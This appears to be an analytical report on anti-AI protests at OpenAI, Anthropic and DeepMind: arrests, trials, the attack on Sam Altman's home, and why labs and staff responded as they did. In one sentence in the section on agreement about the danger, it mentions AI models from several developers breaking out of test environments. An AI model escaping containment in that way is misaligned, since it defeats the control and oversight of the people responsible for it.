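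The number of arrests is less certain, though most accounts give three. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of the movement, cites a local newspaper's list of three people in the police van. The list includes Reichstadter but not Wynd Kaufmyn, although KQED reported that police detained both. Police probably drove three people away and dealt with Kaufmyn separately, which would make at least four arrests.

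OpenAI clearly wanted the protesters off its property. The police offered them a way to continue, but they turned it down and did not try to avoid arrest. KQED reported that Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner readily admitted to stopping OpenAI's business and wanted a trial because it would draw attention to their cause.

### The subpoena served on Altman

The defendants planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. They wanted Sam Altman to testify about that harm.

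On 3 November 2025, Altman had just sat down with the basketball coach Steve Kerr on stage at a San Francisco theatre when a man from the second row jumped onto the stage. The man held out a sheet of paper and said he had a subpoena. The host, Manny Yekutiel, stepped between him and Altman, and theatre security led him away while the audience booed. Yekutiel passed the paper over Altman's shoulder to a security official. According to Simon and Council, California law counts a person as served even if they refuse to take the document.

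The man was an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, though Stop AI claimed he was its public defender. A spokesperson for the office said he had served the subpoena lawfully, after the office had tried several times at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. She didn't say why those attempts failed, so her statement isn't evidence that OpenAI's staff turned the investigators away.

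Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. One of the lawyers declined to comment to KQED. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn hoped to have it reissued, but no account of the trial reports that Altman testified.

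Altman's lawyers had a reasonable case. Nobody claimed that he had seen the blockades, and the defendants did not deny blocking the doors. He was relevant only to the necessity argument, and his views on the danger were already public. Kaufmyn herself quoted his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us".

His testimony would still have had some value to the protesters, because an executive who can ignore a reporter's questions usually has to answer them as a witness under oath. Reichstadter had fasted for a month outside Anthropic, hoping its chief executive would explain himself. The subpoena was these protesters' only attempt to legally compel a lab's chief executive to do so.

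### Reichstadter and the stay-away order

After one of Reichstadter's arrests with Stop AI, a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises. A stay-away order like this can change the terms that police offered in February. Anyone else may stand near the door with a sign, but a person under an order may commit an offence just by being there, depending on the area the order covers.

On Wednesday 3 December 2025, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI. Police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day, and on Friday he was still in the county jail without bond. Nobody has reported who alerted the police. Because he had announced his plans, the police may not have needed a call from OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had locked down its offices over a threat linked to his co-founder, so a visit from him would have been more alarming than in the spring.

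His trial had been due to start that Friday, but the court moved it to 29 January. The outcomes of the alleged breach and the original charges are unknown. He was free by the morning Kaufmyn's trial opened, when he spoke at a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF's report on the event described him as affiliated with Stop AI, although the group says it removed him in 2025.

### Kaufmyn's trial and sentence

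Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF. Weiss-Blatt gives two earlier trial dates, 6 January and 20 October 2025, but trials were probably only scheduled to begin on those dates. Stop AI expected a postponement in January, and two weeks after 20 October it was still writing about its trial in the future tense.

The case concerned only the February blockade. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defence, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. His testimony suggests the jury heard at least some evidence about the dangers of AI. Kaufmyn had told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that.

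A juror could share her fear and still convict her. Her defense also depended on the blockade being a sensible way to prevent the harm, and chaining the door of a closed office on a Saturday delayed very little research. The police had just offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away. Her better argument was that a legal picket would have attracted much less publicity, but attracting publicity is very different from averting an emergency.

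Prosecutors announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had found her guilty of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse

Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan told reporters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The First Amendment protects free speech. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She expected to serve seven days because each day inside counted as two. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

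San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That seems overstated for a sit-in outside a closed office. A chained door can endanger people inside during a fire, but her office's summary of the evidence does not mention anyone trapped or hurt.

Published accounts of the trial don't mention testimony from anyone at OpenAI. The jury learned that the company had called 911, but that evidence could have come from a police officer or a recording of the call. It is also unclear whether OpenAI then pressed for a prosecution or would have been satisfied if the protesters had left.

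Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* broadcast her remarks from the county jail, in which she talked about surveillance, war and lost jobs as well as extinction. It introduced her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI. At most, she was the first to serve a sentence, since Reichstadter had spent at least a night in the same jail system the previous December.

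The sentence brought her more attention than the start of the trial, when Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the opening press conference. The prosecution may also have helped to turn Stop AI away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its attention to City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", but she said the shift had begun before the court ordered her to stay away.

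### The lockdown of 21 November 2025

Kirchner, Kaufmyn's other co-defendant, never reached trial. He missed the hearing on 21 November 2025, the day OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors. The sequence below draws on WIRED's report, Stop AI's public statement and KQED's court coverage.

- **Earlier that week:** Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group said it blocked his access to the money, told the police of its concerns and expelled him. It was last in contact with him on the Thursday evening.
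- **Friday morning:** Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and no sign of him. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he did not appear in court.
- **Just before 11 am:** Police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. A recording of police radio traffic named a suspect and alleged that he might have bought weapons and intended to target other OpenAI sites. Hours earlier, the man whom police named had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI.
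- **The warning to staff:** A member of OpenAI's internal communications team wrote on Slack, the company's messaging system, that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The message said he had been at its San Francisco offices before. The team circulated three pictures of him, and the company told employees to stay inside that afternoon.
- **Later that day:** A senior member of the security team wrote that there was no indication of "active threat activity", but that precautions would continue. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

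WIRED did not name the man. Stop AI named Kirchner in its statement. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, cautioned that it was not yet clear whether he had made the threats. KQED later reported that the authorities believed he had. According to Goldman, callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

These are allegations from callers, and no court has tested them. The warrant was for missing a hearing about the blockades, not for making threats. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and, as of Thursday evening, had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. Weiss-Blatt reports that police warned in early December that he could be armed and dangerous. He was still missing in April 2026. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, she pleaded with him on the group's livestream to get in touch.

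In the statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and wished no harm to anyone, including people developing superintelligence. The group, which had spent months blocking OpenAI's doors, also said it had taken steps to alert security teams at the major US companies. The warning counts in its favour, but the statement's tone was uneven. It ended by telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." On an Effective Altruism Forum page that reproduced WIRED's report, a commenter called that line really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear that Kirchner might hurt them.

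OpenAI's precautions look reasonable. The company had a report of a named man, possibly armed, who knew the building, and keeping people indoors for an afternoon was a minor disruption. But employees learned from its advice on badges and logos that letting a stranger know where they worked could be dangerous, which did not help the protesters who wanted to talk to them.

### The attack on Altman's home

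Less than five months later, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. According to the Associated Press (2026), they allege that he fled on foot and, within an hour, went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. He also allegedly tried to break the building's glass doors with a chair. Police arrested him outside. Nobody was hurt.

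Two days later, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target, so there is not enough evidence to call the shooting a second attack on him.

San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences, and federal prosecutors brought separate charges. Jenkins called the attack an attempt on Altman's life and an extreme danger to people around him and those who work for his company, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best". She said prosecutors had clearly overcharged the case, and his lawyers said he had been in an acute mental health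 crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing in California, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence to hold a trial.

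PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Both had encountered him online. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Holly Elmore said that PauseAI US organised its volunteers elsewhere and that he had never had an official role. She was on her way to a peaceful demonstration at the US Capitol when reporters began asking about him, and she felt "really smeared" by the connection.

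Stop AI said that he had introduced himself on its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. The groups' rules therefore seem to have worked on the forum, but organisers who ban violent talk still can't know what a silent member is planning. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

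Weiss-Blatt thought the groups bore more responsibility than this. She told Goldman that when prominent figures keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower turns to extreme action. In the Techdirt article she had also quoted a September 2024 post by Reichstadter, who wrote that if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Reichstadter's known protests have all been nonviolent, but it would be understandable if a security guard who had read that post watched him closely.

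Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring peaceful critics could cause resentment and, in fringe cases, violence, though he did not blame the attack on the groups' existence.

Weiss-Blatt is right that predictions of doom can matter to someone already inclined to violence, and Moreno-Gama allegedly had a manifesto that warned of extinction. But the argument applies to lab executives as much as to protesters, because both have issued these warnings. As Nolan pointed out, the industry has spent years telling the public that its products might help people build bioweapons or even cause human extinction. Very few of the many people who have heard such warnings have attacked anyone. The mental health crisis that Moreno-Gama's lawyers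 describe may explain more, if their account holds up in court.

That week Roon, an X account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the labs were "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust in ai" to score minor points against each other. Roon blamed the companies' lobbyists, publicity and lawsuits. The passage Nolan quoted does not mention the attack or the protesters, so it seems to be more a complaint about competition between labs than a reply to critics.

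### Washington and Anthropic

Police made 13 arrests in August 2026 when students occupied OpenAI's Washington office, according to GeekWire. Police usually clear an office only after a tenant or landlord complains, so OpenAI or the building's owner probably asked them to remove the students, but neither has said so publicly.

On 19 November, dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway of Anthropic's headquarters from around noon. The San Francisco Focal reports that private security guards tried and failed to persuade them to leave, and that police then came and made arrests at about 2:30 pm. The Focal is a weak source, but its account fits Pho's report that at least four people were in handcuffs by that time. Nobody rushed to clear the entrance, since the protesters had held it for over two hours by then. It is unclear whether the guards worked for Anthropic or the landlord, and which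 of them, if either, called the police.

Police Lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho that the four, including Reichstadter, would get a ticket and a court date before officers released them. The same day in New York, police arrested at least four protesters who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq exchange's building (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). That protest was separate from the one at Anthropic's door and was largely about the risk to people's pensions if AI shares collapse.

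Reichstadter had spent 30 days outside the same Anthropic building in September 2025, and there is no report that guards or police tried to move him. He told Gazetteer SF that he ended the fast because his "body was beginning to shut down". In November 2026 he was in the doorway instead, though his opinion of Anthropic had hardly changed.

The comparison is imperfect because one man in a chair is easier to tolerate than dozens of people, and Anthropic had more reason to want a clear entrance on the day its shares began trading. Still, police drew the same distinction at OpenAI in February 2025, when they told a group in front of a chained door that it could continue protesting from the pavement. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have tolerated protesters as long as people could get in and out. This tolerance made the fast legally safe but easy to ignore, which helps explain why someone who had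 gone a month without an answer might try the door.

Reichstadter's treatment shows how much a court order matters. When he blocked Anthropic's entrance, he could expect to be ticketed and released. A year earlier, he was jailed without bond after he went to protest outside OpenAI despite a judge's order to stay away.

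## Why the labs and their staff responded as they did

Police removed some of the protesters because of blocked doors and court orders, but those don't explain why executives left letters unanswered or why most employees seem to have walked past. Companies may routinely ignore small protests. Employees may share the protesters' fears but think they can do more good by staying in their jobs. They may also find speaking out too risky, or worry that a protester will attack them.

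One employee could easily have all of these reasons at once, but each leads to different expectations about who would speak, when and to whom.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate practice | Labs ignore small protests or issue bland statements, and respond more when a complaint attracts wide attention | DeepMind's general statement in 2025; Anthropic's fuller answer to Coxon in 2026 | Neither hunger striker is known to have received a reply, despite national coverage |
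| Agreement about the danger, with a belief in staying | Worried staff keep their jobs and can say why | Two DeepMind employees' reported reasons; similar public statements by Anthropic staff | Few employees are known to have stopped to talk, even at Anthropic |
| Costs of speaking | Staff talk anonymously, or wait until they have left | The anonymous conversations outside DeepMind; the resignations of Coxon and Turner | More than 1,300 lab employees signed a public letter, and a few criticised their own company by name |
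| Fear for physical safety | Staff avoid protesters more after November 2025, and more again after April 2026 | People avoided eye contact at OpenAI in March 2026 | Reichstadter reported averted eyes at Anthropic in September 2025 |

### Ordinary corporate practice

Brayden King of Northwestern University has done much of the research on how companies respond to activists. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 to test what made companies more likely to give in. Companies gave in more often when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if they had already suffered falling sales or attacks on their reputation.

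In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King studied what companies say after a boycott. The published version covers 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and measures companies' "prosocial claims" (public statements about their good works and values). Companies made more of these claims once a boycott had begun. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, the companies most likely to make them had a good reputation to protect. In a seminar talk, King (2021) complained that social movements too often get only symbolic gestures from companies.

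The labs' responses are largely consistent with these studies. DeepMind responded to questions about the hunger strikes with a statement about the benefits of AI and its commitment to safety, a prosocial claim that avoids the complaint. Anthropic gave a longer answer of the same kind after Coxon resigned. His post had over 115 million views within two days (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), so the company could hardly assume it had gone unnoticed.

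In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly went back to the Pentagon to ask for more safeguards, because an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. Platformer said the company was facing a "full-blown PR crisis" over its Pentagon contract, and Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT were getting tens of thousands of upvotes. That same week, OpenAI ignored a reporter's question about the three dozen protesters outside its office. The request was probably a response to the wider outcry, and OpenAI would probably have made it without the protest.

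The hunger strikes are a harder case because they did get national coverage. But a fast outside an AI lab is less likely to win a concession than a boycott of a consumer company. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes market disruption, which makes it harder for a company to obtain and use resources, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties such as the press. Reichstadter and Trazzi could hope only to damage the labs' image, since they were not asking customers to leave. QuitGPT was, so it is the closest match to the boycotts King studied. Even so, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $21.4 billion to $25 billion in the two months before the picket, so it was not vulnerable in the way a company with falling sales is.

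The demands were also much larger. A clothing company can change a supplier and still sell clothes, but Anthropic could not have met Reichstadter's main demand and remained an AI developer. King found his boycotts in newspapers, so his sample leaves out those that no reporter covered, and his results may make protest look more effective than it usually is. Most pickets at the labs were so small that comparable boycotts might have been left out.

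The hunger strikers also mostly lacked a way to put pressure on the companies through investors. King's talk cites a finding that protests lower companies' share prices, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in 2025. Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change* reports that King found shareholder activism affected a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts did, because analysts assume shareholders know something about the business. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 may therefore have given campaigners a better way to influence the company than protesting at its offices.

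Staff may matter more to an AI lab than to most boycotted companies, which partly supports the protesters' strategy. In a leaked memo about the Pentagon contract, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the military's terms mainly because its leaders "cared about placating employees". He was attacking a rival, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. But if he was even partly right, OpenAI's leaders took employees' opinions into account when negotiating, which they have never visibly done with protesters' opinions.

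Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta's 2016 review, *Social Activism in and around Organizations*, helps explain that difference. It organises earlier research around the distinction between insiders, such as employees, and outsiders, such as independent campaign groups, and has no sample of its own. Insiders know how a company works and can reach the people who make decisions, but they depend on it for their living. Outsiders can say what they like but struggle to get a hearing. When Anthropic answered Coxon, he had just become an outsider but still had an insider's knowledge, which Reichstadter never had.

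The best explanation for the companies' silence is that companies routinely ignore protesters. This doesn't assume that any executive felt guilty or secretly agreed with anyone. Answering would also have invited more questions. One critic of the hunger strikes pointed out that a reply from Hassabis might have led a journalist to press Amodei for one. Routine explains individual employees' behavior less well, though people everywhere walk past strangers with signs. It would help to know whether lab staff stopped less often than others using the buildings, such as construction workers and delivery drivers, but nobody has made that comparison.

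### Agreement about the danger

Until September 2026, most of the evidence that lab employees shared the protesters' fears but chose to stay came from the hunger strikers' reports of anonymous conversations. Then two senior Anthropic employees said much the same in public, in response to Coxon's resignation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

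Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

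Coxon described the same reasoning, which he had rejected. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. A DeepMind employee reportedly gave the London strikers a very similar argument. Coxon's description doesn't prove that the conversation happened as the strikers told it, but it makes their account much more believable, because it shows that some people who build these systems think this way.

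It is harder to say how many. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, so they are more likely than most of their colleagues to worry about extinction. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan also cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. A researcher with that estimate might sympathise with a hunger striker, or might think the risk low enough to keep working on AI.

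Hubinger and Marks wrote in September 2026, a year after Reichstadter's fast, when models from several developers had broken out of test environments. People who agreed with the protesters then may not have agreed with them a year earlier.

But agreement is a poor explanation for walking past the protesters. An employee who thought Reichstadter was right about the danger had more to say to him than one who thought he was a crank. Believing it was better to stay at the lab explains why that employee still went in to work, and perhaps why they found the conversation awkward. It doesn't explain why they would avoid Trazzi, who was asking for a conditional pledge that they could support without resigning. Employees who agreed must have had another reason to stay silent, and the possible consequences of speaking are an obvious candidate.

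Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This was his impression, but if he is right, the executives who didn't answer the letters were probably among the people who took the danger most seriously. Disbelief would then be an unlikely reason for their silence, and ordinary corporate caution a more likely one.

### What speaking can cost an employee

In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. They wrote to the company's safety oversight groups about the dismissals and published the letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied on X the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

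Korbak said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July hack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the company's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

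OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence. The researchers have an interest in saying they were punished for their principles, as OpenAI does in presenting the dismissals as a matter of confidentiality. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while trying to make a model safer. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes only that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies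 to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) goes further and treats the firings as evidence against self-regulation, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and is not neutral.

Uncertainty about exactly what the three did wrong may matter more to their colleagues than the truth, because it leaves them unable to tell which conversations are safe. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect. That effect can't explain most of the encounters with protesters, because nearly all of them happened before October 2026.

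Earlier cases could have influenced staff. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Both researchers had spent time on safety work. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, as King's research on publicity might have predicted.

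Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former OpenAI and DeepMind employees who then published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

Sayidali and colleagues add that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Here too, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI was retaliating.

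DeepMind has its own non-disparagement terms. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (November 2026) reported that staff were challenging a lifetime clause that they feared could silence warnings about AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration at the London office. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says that most of the London staff signed the agreement when they joined. Dozens discussed it in a special group, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One anonymous employee thought management's main aim was to intimidate staff.

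According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said that it doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left, and that new recruits now sign different terms. Researchers want Google to change the old contracts as well. They have a good case, because the clause can still frighten people who have no guarantee that the company will never enforce it.

Most of DeepMind's London staff had presumably signed these terms before Trazzi began his protest outside. Yet he reported more conversations with staff there than Reichstadter did at Anthropic. The clause evidently didn't stop everyone from talking, though it may help explain why almost all who did stayed anonymous. Telling a hunger striker that AI might kill everyone doesn't obviously disparage Google, but saying that DeepMind broke its safety promises comes much closer to doing so.

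Shares give employees a different reason for caution. Anthropic is heading for a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding could be worth a great deal. Coxon, who left the company after four months, told Mills that staff must stay for six before any of their equity vests, meaning that it becomes theirs to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that several Google researchers who resigned over safety had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested.

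Employees can speak out without resigning and losing shares that way, but they may also lose unvested shares if the company fires them. Owning shares could also affect what employees believe. Someone whose savings depend on Anthropic has a financial reason to find its arguments convincing, and may never feel that they are keeping quiet about anything.

Many employees have nevertheless spoken out. Hubinger criticised Anthropic's lack of a plan under his own name, and Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. Neither is known to have suffered for it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies. The labs seem to tolerate warnings about AI in general better than disclosures of confidential information, which would fit both the dismissals and the many signatures on July's staff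 letter.

All of this evidence is about speech in general, so it can't show why any particular employee walked past a protester. No known rule at any of the three labs forbids staff from greeting a hunger striker.

### Fear for physical safety

OpenAI's staff had good reason to be nervous of strangers after the November 2025 lockdown, and more reason after the attack on Altman's home the following April. If fear of such attacks were the main reason staff avoided protesters, they should have become less approachable after each event.

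Reichstadter reported that staff averted their eyes outside Anthropic in September 2025. This was two months before the lockdown, so fear caused by the lockdown or the later attack can't explain it. Platformer reported similar behaviour outside OpenAI in March 2026, after the lockdown but before the attack, and fear might explain some of that. No reporter seems to have described how staff behaved at a weekday protest outside OpenAI after April.

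These observations don't make a proper before-and-after comparison. They involve different companies, and a lone man in a chair is very different from three dozen people chanting at staff to quit. A fair test would need observations of the same entrance before and after November 2025, and nobody is known to have made them.

Some employees may also have felt a more general fear before the lockdown. Reichstadter had helped to blockade OpenAI, and his 2024 post about shooting AGI developers was already public. An Anthropic employee who knew this might have hurried past him. But there is no evidence that many knew, and Anthropic let him sit there for 30 days, so the company can't have thought him very dangerous.

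The staff letter of July 2026 is some evidence that fear was not a dominant motive. Eight months after OpenAI advised its employees to hide their badges and logos, about 350 of them signed a public letter that identified them as lab employees. Signing a letter online is less frightening than talking to a stranger on the pavement, but someone whose main worry was being identified by strangers would probably not have signed.

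Fear is much more convincing as an explanation of what OpenAI did as a company. A report that a man who knew the building might be armed is enough to explain a lockdown, whatever the company thought of his politics. It doesn't explain why the press office ignored questions about peaceful pickets.

### Whether the three labs really differ

Police responded differently at each lab mostly because the protesters used different tactics. Activists spent months chaining OpenAI's doors, while Anthropic and DeepMind mostly faced people sitting quietly outside. When protesters blocked Anthropic's entrance in November 2026, police arrested them there as well. These different tactics also make it hard to conclude from a comparison of the labs that OpenAI was hostile, Anthropic evasive and DeepMind the most willing to talk.

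Press attention explains some of the remaining difference between the companies. Nolan observed in April 2026 that, outside the big technology centres, most people who can name an AI company name OpenAI. A company that attracts more protests and more questions from reporters will build up a longer record of ignoring them, even if it is no more likely than its rivals to ignore any one of them.

The layout of the offices may also matter, although nobody has compared them. The Standard placed Reichstadter near "an entrance" to Anthropic's building. If there were others, staff could have used them to avoid him without his knowing. If there had been only one main door, he would have encountered many more employees, even if their views were the same.

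The labs' cultures probably do differ. Coxon, who compared OpenAI and Anthropic, had worked at both, and Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. But he had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he made the comparison while explaining why he had resigned. Some people at OpenAI were also candid, and made some of the bluntest comments of anyone who signed the letter.

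A lab's culture is also a poor predictor of how its staff responded to protesters. Most of the known conversations between staff and protesters took place at DeepMind, although Trazzi had expected them at Anthropic. His friendships at DeepMind may explain this.

The second San Francisco march, in July 2026, came closest to allowing a fair comparison of the labs, because the same crowd visited offices of all three on the same day. But the march was on a Saturday, and no published account describes how staff at any of the labs reacted.
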